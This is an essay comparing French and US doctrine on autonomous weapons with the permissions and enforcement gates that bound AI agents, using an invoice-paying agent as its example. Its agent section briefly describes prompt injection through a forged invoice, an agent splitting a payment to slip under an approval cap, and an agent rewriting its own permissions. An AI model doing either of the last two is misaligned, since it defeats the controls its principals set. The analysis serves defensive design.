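# Delegating bounded authority to machines: military doctrine and AI agent permissions

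## What it means to give a machine limited authority

A machine has bounded authority when a person lets it choose and carry out some actions without asking first, within limits that person set beforehand. Armed forces have used such machines for decades. Once the crew of a US warship has activated its Phalanx gun, the gun detects, classifies and fires on incoming threats without anyone approving each shot. More recently, companies and public offices have begun to run AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling other software over many steps. Managers there must likewise decide which files an agent may open, how much money it may spend and when its work ends.

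Two military texts deal with such limits at length. One is the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09 (text of January 2023), and the other is the French Defense Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021). The Committee's eighteen members, who include soldiers, jurists and scientists, advise the defense minister. Their opinion is the better place to start because they first had to settle whether a machine can hold authority at all.

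### Delegated authority and assigned tasks

In French military usage, a commander delegates authority by giving a lower commander "a clearly determined part of his authority", within which the lower commander decides. For weapons, the Defense Ethics Committee instead uses the verb *assign* in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). Command assigns the machine certain tasks to compute and carry out, after assessing the situation and under its own responsibility, but transfers none of its authority. The committee calls both notions "centrales", which the official English version translates more weakly as "of higher importance".

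The distinction seems to rest on responsibility. The Committee writes that a weapon is a thing, and that no responsibility can lie with a thing. The opinion does not explicitly connect this to its choice of verb, but the reasoning is presumably that whoever holds authority must answer for how they use it, and a machine cannot hold authority because it cannot answer for anything.

Usage has since become less strict. A later opinion by the same committee, the French defense ministry's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), repeats the point about responsibility but also uses the phrase "level of automaticity and delegation decided by command". Writers on computer security routinely use the word "delegate". Zhou and Zhang's survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), defines a task grant as something that delegates part of the user's authority to an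 agent.

A limit works the same way whether a firm delegates the power to make payments or assigns a payment task. A cap of 5,000 euros, for example, holds or fails regardless of the verb. The verb matters once the money has gone to a fraudster and people ask who is responsible. The French wording is safer in that case because it doesn't let anyone blame the software.

The Committee is just as wary of the word "autonomous". In philosophy, autonomy is the human ability to set one's own rules, and the Committee holds that no machine has it. In its view, a machine's apparent autonomy is automation carried out by software, and people define the software's rules, including any rule that lets the system disregard the others. The Committee therefore uses the meaning from robotics, where an autonomous object can work independently of any other agent, human or machine. The object does this by computing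 and then performing non-trivial actions in changing surroundings, according to a specification that meets some need.

The term "non-trivial" excludes the naval mine, which has one main sensor and one main reaction. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021), who sat on the Committee, distinguishes an automated system, which always reacts the same way to the same stimulus, from an autonomous one, which can learn and adjust. The Committee's definition does not require learning. Using this definition, the Committee rejects "fully autonomous" weapons, which could change their own rules, and accepts "partially autonomous" ones under conditions. France repeated this position to the United Nations in 2024.

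An AI agent is autonomous in the robotics sense more or less by construction. The French sentence saying that people define the machine's rules is true of the permissions around the model, since people write down which actions the agent may take, on what, and under which conditions. It is doubtful as a description of the model itself, because the rule by which a language model picks its next step came from training on a great deal of text, and no programmer wrote it down. The Committee saw this difficulty with machine learning in general, and warned that the correlations such a system calculates are mostly meaningless to a human being.

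### The rules a commander already works under

A commander who assigns tasks to a weapon starts from rules that were there before the weapon. Some of them are rules of engagement, the orders by which commanders control their subordinates' use of deadly force. According to the book chapter *Rules of Engagement*, they first appeared in the 1950s, in the American conflict with North Korea, and at first made little sense to the people fighting. They are not part of the law of war, and the Geneva Conventions do not mention them. They put some targets off-limits and restrict force in some places, but they do not tell a soldier how to carry out the mission, and they never limit self-defense. (That last exception has no obvious counterpart in software. An agent that pays bills has nothing to defend.)

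Above these orders stands the law of war itself, also known as international humanitarian law. Three of its duties matter most here:

- **Distinction**: direct attacks only at combatants and military targets, never at civilians.
- **Proportionality**: do not attack if the civilian harm to expect would be excessive next to the military advantage.
- **Precaution**: take every feasible care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong.

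These duties require judgment, and they bind people. The Committee gives the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Even soldiers do not always resolve this case the same way, and programming a machine to resolve it would be harder still. The Committee therefore wants command to translate the duties into an employment framework before each mission. The framework states the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the engagement rules, and the weapon must never be able to leave it unless the chain of command steps in.

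### One payment, step by step

Permissions do for an agent roughly what an employment framework does for a weapon. Suppose a firm has an agent pay its suppliers. The firm is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organization it acts for. The agent has four tools, which let it read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders, look up the supplier register, and send bank transfers. The finance department has written permissions that allow transfers only to the account recorded in the register for each supplier, and only for an amount that matches a purchase order. A person must approve any transfer above 5,000 euros.

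An invoice for 1,800 euros arrives. The model reads it, finds the order and proposes a tool call, a short structured text that names the transfer tool, the account and the amount. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text. Before the tool can run, software outside the model, called an enforcement point, intercepts the call. In the system that Shaw (2026) tested in *No Decision Without a Record*, the enforcement point is a wrapper around the tool. It sends the call to a separate service, which compares it with the operator's rules and then allows it, denies it or requires a person's approval first.

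The 1,800-euro payment goes through. An invoice for 14,000 euros from another registered supplier is held for the finance manager to review. The sample policy in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) escalates large payments in the same way. A third invoice is for 1,800 euros, but the enforcement point blocks it because the payee's account is not in the register.

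The third invoice shows why the check has to happen outside the model. Text that an agent reads can contain instructions that steer the model. This is called prompt injection, and a forged invoice with the line "our bank details have changed" is a mild form of it. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) concludes that nobody can trust the model's choice of tool, arguments or target on its own. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) keeps language models out of the check and uses fixed rules, which give the same answer for the same inputs. If the rules are unavailable, the action is refused.

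The check also covers what an agent does with the data it can access. Older access control determined whether a user could reach a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that for agents the control moves to the action, so an agent with full permission to read the data can still be blocked from transferring money. For example, the invoice agent may look up any supplier's bank details without having permission to pay that supplier.

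Designers also decide when a person gets involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows one refused call. An assistant reads a calendar, which its permissions allow. It then proposes to look up a salary, using arguments that came from untrusted content, and the check denies the call. The user sees the call only after this denial, in readable form, and can approve it once, narrow the scope or let the refusal stand. A specific request like this is much easier to judge than an open question about whether to allow "this action".

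To test whether such a gate still works when parts of it fail, Shaw crashed the database, killed the decision service and crashed the cache while 17,810 calls went through. Where the operator had set the agent's role to refuse when in doubt, no call ran without a recorded permission. By default, however, the product runs the call and leaves an alert if no answer comes back.

The gate also has to stay out of the agent's reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a design that keeps rules and keys on a different machine from the agent, so that an agent under someone else's influence cannot rewrite its own permissions. The French Committee said that a system does not write its own rules, and meant this almost as a matter of definition. For a software agent, it depends on where the rules are stored, and it stops being true if someone gives the agent write access to that folder.

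Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose glossary already separates permission to read from permission to write. The invoice agent needs to read the supplier register but not to add suppliers to it. If it could add them, the rule about registered accounts would offer very little protection. French military discipline includes a similar duty to use only the force that the mission requires.

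In practice, teams tend to follow the principle less closely over time. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a role with broad read access because that is quick. The work then grows to include fixing what the agent finds, and the team grants a role with broad write access and moves on.

### When a limit carries over

A limit carries over from weapons to software agents if it reduces harm by the same mechanism in both. A gun with ten rounds can do at most ten rounds' worth of damage, however poor its targeting, and a prepaid account holding 10,000 euros limits the damage from an agent's mistakes in the same way. A geographic boundary on a weapon protects the people outside it because the weapon cannot reach them. Requiring an agent to run only in a data center in Lyon does not provide that protection, because a transfer from Lyon can reach any bank in the world.

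A limit that fails this test may still be useful in software for some other reason. That reason needs evidence from software, because military experience with the limit no longer supports using it there.

The Committee would probably object to the comparison. Its first principle is that people should examine autonomy in lethal weapons only as a unique case, made so by the constitutional mission of the armed forces, military ethics and the law of combat. Several of its reasons for rejecting fully autonomous weapons, such as the honor and dignity of French soldiers, are specific to the military and have no bearing on invoices. This is a fair objection to borrowing the whole doctrine, and it is the reason for asking about mechanisms. A time limit or a cap can work in an accounts department even if the values that led an army to adopt it don't apply there.

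Weapons and AI agents differ in four ways that could make a mechanism for limiting authority fail: speed, the absence of distance, the machine's generality, and the possibility that it looks for ways around a limit.

Shaw measured a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer's agents, on a laptop. That is about 3,500 a minute, and a clerk who spent one minute on each would need more than seven working days to review them. War is also fast, and the Committee includes hypersonic missiles and drone swarms among the reasons for having autonomy. But a missile leaves no time to ask anyone, whereas most invoices can wait a few days. People can't check everything an agent does at this speed, but they can often still check the few things that matter.

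Distance and fuel limit what a weapon can reach, even before a commander sets any limits. An AI agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository has all of them within immediate reach. Microsoft points out that each of these connections may look low-risk by itself, but together they let the agent link data and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole.

Authority can also be limited by purpose. The 2025 French defense ministry opinion calls for every military AI system to be tied to clearly defined uses for which people have tested and approved it. This is feasible for a gun that shoots down missiles, but the user of an AI agent typically names a goal and lets the agent choose how to reach it. Different methods use different data and services, as Zhou and Zhang stress, and permission for one does not necessarily cover another. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026)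 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology raised this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for public comment. They left open the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Unlike a mine, an AI agent may find ways around the limits on its authority. If it cannot get approval to pay an invoice of 8,000 euros, it could make two payments of 4,000, each under the cap. This requires no ill will, only persistence and a rule that checks each call separately. Some of the monitors in Zhou and Zhang's survey track the history of calls or a running budget, and would catch the split if both payments passed through them. The Defense Ethics Committee considered enemies who take over a weapon by computer attack and weapons that learn unwanted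 behavior during a mission, but its list of risks does not include a machine that obeys every rule it encounters and still defeats the purpose of the rules.

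## France's line between fully and partially autonomous weapons

On 10 January 2020 the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, asked the newly founded Defense Ethics Committee for an opinion on "autonomous lethal weapon systems". The minister nominates the Committee's members, and they can only give advice. But Pribetich (2026) describes their opinion as the basis of current French doctrine in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (N° 2748)*, written for the National Assembly's European affairs committee.

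The government had already renounced fully autonomous weapons by then. In 2019 Parly had promised that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". But it was not yet settled which weapons the renunciation covered. The Committee wrote a method for judging any weapon, rather than going through existing ones one by one. The method applies to cyber weapons that can kill, for example by attacking a hospital or a power plant, but not to weapons that soldiers steer remotely.

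### The two definitions

The Defense Ethics Committee defines a fully autonomous weapon (*SALA* in French, LAWS in the official English text) as a lethal weapon system with two abilities:

- Its programming makes it "capable of changing its own rules of operation", especially the rules for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use.
- It can compute decisions and act on them "without any assessment of the situation by human military command".

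A partially autonomous weapon (*SALIA*, or PALWS in English) is a lethal weapon system that combines automation with software and fits this description:

- Commanders who have assessed the situation can assign it tasks to compute and carry out, on their own responsibility, inside limits of time and space and under conditions. The tasks belong to critical functions "such as identification, classification, interception and engagement".
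- It has technical safeguards or built-in features that prevent failures and misuse. These also keep commanders from giving up two duties, which are to assess the situation and to report.

France's distinction depends on what a weapon can do. A weapon that can rewrite its rules for choosing targets is fully autonomous even if it has never done so.

The tasks that commanders may assign include engagement, meaning the use of force against a selected target. So a partially autonomous weapon may find a target and fire at it without anyone approving the shot. "Partially" means that the weapon cannot change its own limits, and has little to do with how closely a person follows each attack. French politicians often describe the category as if it were stricter.

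### Where mere automation ends

Automated weapons, such as naval mines and the proximity fuze on an air-to-air missile, are not even partially autonomous, because they involve no decision-making in the robotics sense. The same is true of low-level functions such as holding altitude or maintaining contact, which in the Committee's view raise no particular ethical issues.

The Committee sorts weapons by the kind of decision the machine computes, not by how dangerous they are. It therefore puts mines at the low end of the scale, even though a mine kills without anyone deciding on that particular victim, and the person who laid it may have left long before. Mines also have their own rules, in a protocol on mines and booby traps to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013.

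The line is less clear for the Phalanx gun. The Committee mentions it when explaining how hard it could be to establish responsibility after an accident with a partially autonomous weapon, which suggests that the gun belongs in or near that category. But *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), the report of a parliamentary fact-finding mission, treats the Phalanx as automated because it always responds to a known threat in the same way and cannot adapt to a change in its surroundings. The Committee attaches a long list of conditions to partially autonomous weapons, so a manufacturer has some reason to call a product automated.

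### The argument for renouncing fully autonomous weapons

The Committee mostly presents its reasons as a list of conclusions, and readers have to piece together the steps between them from the rest of the opinion. The argument seems to run as follows:

1. The use of armed force requires a commander who assesses the situation and answers for the result.
2. A system that can alter its own rules beyond the set framework acts without that assessment.
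3. Nobody in the chain of command has therefore decided on what such a system does.
4. Its use would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitution and leave no assurance that the forces are obeying the law of war.

The premise about the commander is well grounded in French law. Soldiers must obey orders and are responsible for the missions they receive. Military leaders answer for the use of force under the authority of the president and the government. The Committee uses "situation assessment" to mean the reasoning in which a commander considers every factor affecting the military situation and decides what to do.

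It is less clear when this reasoning has to take place. The Committee accepts that, with a partially autonomous weapon, it can take place before launch. The premise must therefore mean that the commander's judgment, whenever it was made, covers what the weapon goes on to do, even if the commander doesn't judge each target as it appears.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about altered rules, which doesn't hold for every change of rules. For example, a commander might assess one set of rules for daylight and another for darkness, then allow the weapon to switch between them at dusk. The weapon would change its rules, but the commander would already have assessed both sets. The Committee's definition excludes this case because it only covers changes "beyond a determined framework of use".

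The distinction now depends on how wide the framework is, which is a problem. A commander might tell a weapon to attack any military vehicle in a province for a month. The weapon would never need to change a rule, so it would count as partially autonomous, even though the commander's assessment would be out of date within days. The Committee wants an employment framework for each mission, which should discourage such orders, but its definition requires limits without specifying how wide they can be.

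The idea of a machine changing its own rules may be incoherent. The Committee notes in passing that some experts call it an oxymoron, since a person would have had to program the ability. The Committee's own view that people write all of a machine's rules supports this objection. The distinction is probably between rules that people have examined and rules that software works out during a mission, which nobody has examined. The French joint doctrine center (CICDE), whose definitions the Committee reprints, also has this distinction in mind when it links full autonomy to unsupervised learning.

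If the premises hold, the break in the chain of command follows almost by definition. The conflict with the constitutional principle also follows directly, because the principle requires that France's political authorities be free to use the armed forces as they decide, and a weapon that sets its own mission takes away some of that freedom.

The Committee concludes only that nobody could be assured that fully autonomous weapons would comply with the law of war, not that they would necessarily break it. Part of this concern also applies to partially autonomous weapons, because fixed rules do not make it any easier to tell a fighter from a civilian. Fixed rules do, however, give lawyers something to test. States that are party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must examine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. If the weapon's software later rewrites its rules,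 that examination no longer describes the weapon in use.

The Committee adds that fully autonomous weapons would be contrary to military ethics, by which it means the honor, dignity, humanity and controlled use of force to which French soldiers commit themselves. It also warns, without citing evidence, of an identity crisis in the armed forces. The ethical argument is harder to assess because the Committee holds that assigning functions to partially autonomous weapons is not in itself contrary to a soldier's honor or dignity. It does not seem clear why using a machine that kills under fixed rules would be compatible with honor if using one that has amended those rules would not. The only available explanation seems to be that no commander has made the decision in the second case, which repeats the argument about command.

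The Committee therefore wants France to refuse to use, manufacture or export fully autonomous weapons. It would still allow research, partly so that French forces can defend themselves against a less scrupulous enemy.

### Does the ban cover anything?

The Committee notes that the weapons France rejects "do not yet exist", so critics can say that France has given up nothing. Jeangène Vilmer, who helped draft the opinion, raises this objection too. He asks whether France is rejecting something nobody ever wanted, and thereby making the weapons that armies do want look legitimate.

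There is good evidence for the first half of that. The specialists who spoke to de Ganay and Gouttefarde said that no military leader anywhere would accept a machine outside his control. They could imagine only a terrorist group releasing one, or a retreating army leaving one behind to slow its pursuers, as armies have done with minefields.

Jeangène Vilmer calls the concern legitimate, but denies that the Committee meant to approve of anything. He argues that people treat autonomy as all or nothing, while in weapons it will grow by degrees. In his account, setting the extreme case aside moves the discussion to the weapons that matter, which then have to meet conditions. This is a reasonable defense of the partially autonomous category, but it more or less implies that France gives up little at present by renouncing fully autonomous weapons. The renunciation matters more for the future, because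 the Committee thinks such weapons could be built in the medium term, and a rule against making or exporting them lets French companies know in advance what they may not develop.

The objection is much weaker for software. An invoice agent crosses the French line if it gains write access to its own permissions. This can happen through carelessness and doesn't require a technical breakthrough.

Whether the class of fully autonomous weapons is empty also depends on who defines it. Several definitions circulate in France, and they differ a good deal:

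| Whose definition | A weapon is fully autonomous if | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Ethics Committee | it can change its own rules beyond the framework and act without command's assessment | nothing that exists yet |
| Joint doctrine center | it can act outside its initial programming, and command can neither control it nor deactivate it | nothing that exists yet |
| de Ganay and Gouttefarde, in words | it chooses and engages targets alone in a changing environment | potentially weapons that a supervisor can still switch off |
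| de Ganay and Gouttefarde, on a scale from L0 to L5 | it reaches L5, where people can stop it only by destroying it | nothing that exists yet |
| Campaigners, as the two deputies describe them | it is a robotic weapon that can kill | even remotely piloted drones |

The two deputies' definition of a fully autonomous weapon does not quite match their scale. It would also fit level L4, where the system decides to fire on a target it has selected and a supervisor can still disable it, but they count only L5 as fully autonomous. This lets them conclude that no such weapon exists, while some of the people they heard, using broader definitions, said that autonomous weapons already existed.

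The deputies' scale and the Committee's definition also measure different things. A munition that follows fixed rules but has no radio link, and so cannot be recalled after launch, comes close to L5 on the deputies' scale. It does not meet the Committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, because it hasn't changed any rules. A system that rewrites its targeting rules but has a working off switch would be L4 on the deputies' scale, but the Committee would reject it. A government that says it renounces fully autonomous weapons should say which of these two standards it is using.

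### Paragraph 55 and the need for safeguards

The Committee calls the use of fully autonomous weapons "absolutely contrary" to constitutional principle. But in paragraph 55 of the opinion, it does not rule out exceptional cases in which overriding a weapon's specifications would bring an operational advantage, and it says that command might find this acceptable.

The Committee does not make it entirely clear who would do the overriding. If a commander does it, the argument is unaffected, because a person has assessed the situation and changed the mission. But the sentence comes right after a description of software that can go beyond the limits of its mission, so the Committee may have meant the machine. In that case, it has admitted that a commander might want the ability it rejects. For example, the crew of a ship attacked from an unexpected direction might want a gun that fired outside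 the sector they had assigned to it.

The Committee therefore concludes, in its principle P5, that the distinction between the categories "cannot hinge solely on proper human use of the system". It must also rest on safeguards, which can be technical devices, qualification and certification, or a design that prevents failures, misuse and the surrender of human prerogatives.

This is probably the most useful idea in the opinion. Without it, an army could buy a weapon that can extend its own mission, order its crews never to enable that function, and call the weapon partially autonomous. Under P5, the order isn't enough to qualify the weapon as partially autonomous. The Committee observes elsewhere that misuse of a weapon is always possible, despite any precautions. Crews would be most tempted to enable the function under the pressure of an attack.

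P5 leaves two gaps, however. One is that neither definition covers a weapon that follows fixed rules but lacks safeguards. It is not fully autonomous, because it can't change its rules, and it is not partially autonomous, because that definition requires safeguards. The Committee would presumably still refuse to use it.

The other gap is more serious. Pribetich says the French criterion is too formal and could be circumvented. He expects that states would build weapons just below any threshold and keep the ability to make them more autonomous quickly once a war required it. He compares this, with reservations, to states that stop just short of building a nuclear weapon.

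Safeguards like those in P5 help much more against a careless crew or an impatient commander than against the state that owns the weapon, because the engineers who installed a software lock can usually remove it. Certification by people outside the chain of command would make it harder to remove a lock secretly, but the Committee does not propose it.

### A loitering munition and a swarm

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Jeangène Vilmer counts two of them, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, among existing weapons that could be called partially autonomous.

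Suppose a commander sends such a munition to destroy air-defense radars of one type, inside a box twenty kilometers wide, within two hours. The munition searches, classifies what it sees and attacks without anyone approving the dive. It carries out every critical function on the Committee's list, but it is still partially autonomous if it has the safeguards. It would be fully autonomous if its software could enlarge the box or add trucks to the target list when it found no radar. A much simpler munition that has one sensor and can only respond to any radar signal by diving at it would be hard to distinguish from the mine.

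The same airframe can fall into any of the categories depending on its software, so the model name does not determine the category. An outsider who watched three of these airframes attack the same radar, each running different software, would see no difference. This makes the French line difficult for an enemy or a treaty inspector to verify, and they would have to rely on France's own account.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. Suppose twelve drones set out to attack eight missile launchers that command has listed individually. Enemy fire brings down two drones, and the others divide up the targets again without asking anyone, but the target list and the rules stay the same. According to de Ganay and Gouttefarde, the French navy's combat system, when set to automatic, already redistributes weapons and targets as a threat develops and fires in sequences that it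 constantly recalculates. They treat this system as merely automated. The drones that are to accompany Europe's planned fighter aircraft will also be able to reassign targets, though with the pilot's permission.

The swarm would count as fully autonomous, however, if its software could decide on its own to attack a command post that it came across and that was not on the list. Only the chain of command may change targets during a mission.

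But the commander could have described the targets as a class, for example all enemy military installations in the valley. The attack on the command post would then fall within the framework, and the swarm would again be partially autonomous because of the order's wording, even though the drones did exactly the same thing.

The Defense Ethics Committee writes that partially autonomous weapons may carry software that uses what it has learned to change the weapon's own rules, or those of another such weapon, during a mission. This resembles the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, but the Committee says the framework set by command must prevail here as well. The passages are compatible only if the changes stay within that framework. A swarm could then learn a better way to approach the launchers it was sent to attack, but could not choose other targets.

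### French positions since 2021

The Committee returned to the subject in January 2025, in the French defense ministry's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces*. The new opinion builds on the 2021 one without restating or changing its definitions. The Committee warns against confusing military AI with autonomous weapons, which are only a small part of it. In its view, an AI technology is not a weapon in itself, so a treaty could not ban it as an unlawful weapon, although some uses of it may be unlawful.

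They also place no research subject off-limits, because France needs to know what an enemy could use against it, though researchers should reflect on the ethics of their work. The 2021 opinion had already supported research, but with more emphasis on controls to prevent a gradual slide toward weapons beyond human control.

The larger change concerns the degree of automation. In 2021 the Committee was mainly interested in whether a weapon was fully or partially autonomous. In 2025 it wants commanders to be able to adjust the level of automation for certain functions as circumstances change, for instance during a saturation attack, when more threats arrive than people can handle. Humans must still weigh the risks and decide whether to accept them.

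This is compatible with the older line as long as a person makes the adjustment. But it makes Pribetich's worry more immediate, because a weapon with an adjustable level of automation always carries the software for the highest level, and a rule about who may change the setting keeps it at a lower one.

The National Assembly's European affairs committee took up the French distinction on 17 June 2026, when it adopted a resolution supporting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The original draft used a broad definition from the UN expert group, which covers weapons that can select and engage a target without intervention by a human user. The deputy Constance Le Grip objected that this could include missile defenses already in service. At her request, the committee added that the definition excludes systems with autonomous functions "under human control" and that regulated use of those systems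 remains possible.

This change protects the partially autonomous category, but makes it depend heavily on what "control" means. Pribetich, the resolution's rapporteur, supported the change and gave a guided missile as an example of a partially autonomous weapon. That example stretches the category considerably, because the Committee's opinion doesn't apply to a missile if a soldier steers it remotely.

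Le Grip also wanted to replace "effective" human control with "appropriate" control. She argued that "effective" suggests direct and continuous intervention throughout a mission, whereas France has long held that the degree and timing of control depend on the weapon and the context. Stricter control beforehand, such as testing the software and limiting where and when the weapon can operate, would permit more autonomy afterward. Pribetich answered that control is effective when a person understands the system well enough, can detect its errors, and has the time and power to stop it. The committee kept the word "effective".

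Le Grip's reading is closer to the 2021 opinion, in which commanders exercise much of their control before launch. Under Pribetich's reading, a loitering munition that has lost its radio link would fail the test, even if it stayed inside its assigned area and attacked only the specified type of radar.

This dispute reflects a disagreement about who decides to fire. De Ganay and Gouttefarde wrote in 2020 that commanders could never leave this decision to an autonomous system. Pribetich describes partially autonomous weapons as those in which a human makes the final decision to engage. During the debate, another deputy, Aurélien Saintoul, said that French doctrine guarantees a "human in the loop" for every weapon. The Committee's definition contains no such guarantee and includes engagement among the tasks that command may assign. Elsewhere in the opinion, the Committee asks whether opening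 fire should be an exception and leaves the answer to a risk analysis.

The deputies' resolution ends with a request that the government clarify, publicly and transparently, its position on autonomy in lethal weapons.

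## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The United States issued the first government policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The Pentagon replaced it on 25 January 2023 with a revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, but the January 2023 text is still the latest public version, and all quotations from the directive below come from it.

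Unlike the French opinion, which advises a minister, the US directive is an order that binds weapon designers, testers and commanders, but only within the department. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. The directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, but not to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons.

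Horowitz (2025) recalls in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive partly to correct both misreadings of the policy.

### Who selects the target

The directive defines three kinds of weapon:

- An autonomous weapon system can, after someone activates it, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
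- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an example.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Even a missile that finds its target only after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the selected target is in view when the missile's sensor switches on.

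The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous depends on how large a "specific target group" can be. The 2012 policy didn't define the term. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, considers the new definition the directive's most significant clarification. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who picks six tanks on a screen has therefore selected the targets. If the operator orders an attack on any tank of that model, the weapon selects the targets. The invoice agent could work either way. A manager might release three named invoices, or authorize every invoice that matches a purchase order.

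Even the clarified definition leaves hard cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, which would leave software to determine which tanks the operator meant.

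The definitions also overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if people *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and some weapons fit both descriptions. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior approval even if crews seldom switch it on. But a manufacturer could argue that, although its software can select targets, the weapon has no mode in which anyone is meant to use that ability.

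The US directive requires protection against tampering, and it forbids commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways that would need approval. But that prohibition is only an instruction to people, and the French Committee would not accept it as a sufficient safeguard.

### One munition, two categories

The loitering munition from the previous section, which searches for one type of radar inside a fixed area, is autonomous under the US directive. The commander chose only a type of radar, which is not a specific target group, so the munition selects each radar it attacks. Under the French opinion, the same munition is only partially autonomous, provided it has the required safeguards, because the commander set its rules and it cannot change them.

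The US definition depends on who selects the target, and the French one on who sets the rules. Other weapons also change category from one text to the other:

| Weapon | US directive (January 2023) | French opinion (April 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | not covered | automated |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | operator-supervised autonomous | partially autonomous or automated (French sources differ) |
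| Munition sent to attack one radar that an operator selected | semi-autonomous | automated or partially autonomous, depending on its software |
| Munition that hunts one type of radar inside a fixed box | autonomous | partially autonomous |
| Munition that can enlarge its box or add trucks to its target list | autonomous | fully autonomous |

The Israeli Harpy drone, which has attacked radar emitters since the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous in the US sense, as Just Security notes, but may be merely automated in the French sense, like a mine.

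These differences make some public statements look more opposed than they are. An American official might say that US policy permits autonomous weapons, while a French minister might say that France has renounced fully autonomous ones. Both governments could still permit the munition that hunts radars within a fixed area.

France would refuse to use a munition that can enlarge its own mission, while the United States would send it to senior officials for review. The officials would probably reject it if it could exceed the time and area limits its commander intended. However, the directive does not clearly prohibit a weapon that can extend its own search if the commander wants it to.

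### Human judgment without approval of each strike

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and American diplomats have relied on it in United Nations talks ever since.

Horowitz reads the directive as requiring an informed human decision before force is used, made by someone who is accountable for it. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It also does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", which Horowitz says was left out intentionally.

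Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile in an area where radio links don't work. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile. It then switches on its seeker, finds a target by analyzing images, and destroys it. Nobody can call it back after launch. Horowitz counts two human judgments, one by the commander and one by the operator, and says the same is true of today's radar-guided AIM-120 missile. He sees the new missile's smarter seeker as the difference.

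This is a good argument against requiring approval for every strike, since that would ban weapons that air forces have used for decades. But the smarter seeker matters more than Horowitz suggests. If the seeker picks an aircraft that no operator had selected, the directive defines the missile as autonomous, and it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who determines it. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the surroundings in which a weapon operates. Horowitz's other examples fit this explanation. He can easily imagine software that recognizes enemy ships or aircraft very accurately, but he expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight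 because it could meet many different things on the ground.

The directive partly answers who decides what "appropriate" judgment means. Senior officials must verify that each weapon they review allows such judgment, so in practice they define the term. But many weapons are exempt from this review, and the officials do not publish their decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard is precise inside the Pentagon.

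The main rival phrase, "meaningful human control", is no more precise. The US government has consistently opposed it because the phrase suggests more supervision than many existing guided weapons have.

Even Pentagon officials misstate the directive, which does not require a human in the loop. In June 2026 one of them told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". French politicians have made the same mistake about their own doctrine. Horowitz would drop "in the loop" for conventional weapons because it suggests that someone is always watching, but would keep it for nuclear weapons, for which a 2022 US policy review promised a human in the loop.

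### Two rounds of approval

Most autonomous weapons that are not purely defensive need approval twice, in addition to the checks that every US weapon goes through. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, or operational use. Formal development starts after a program has matured its technology and completed a preliminary design review, so research, experiments and prototypes need no approval under the directive.

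| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
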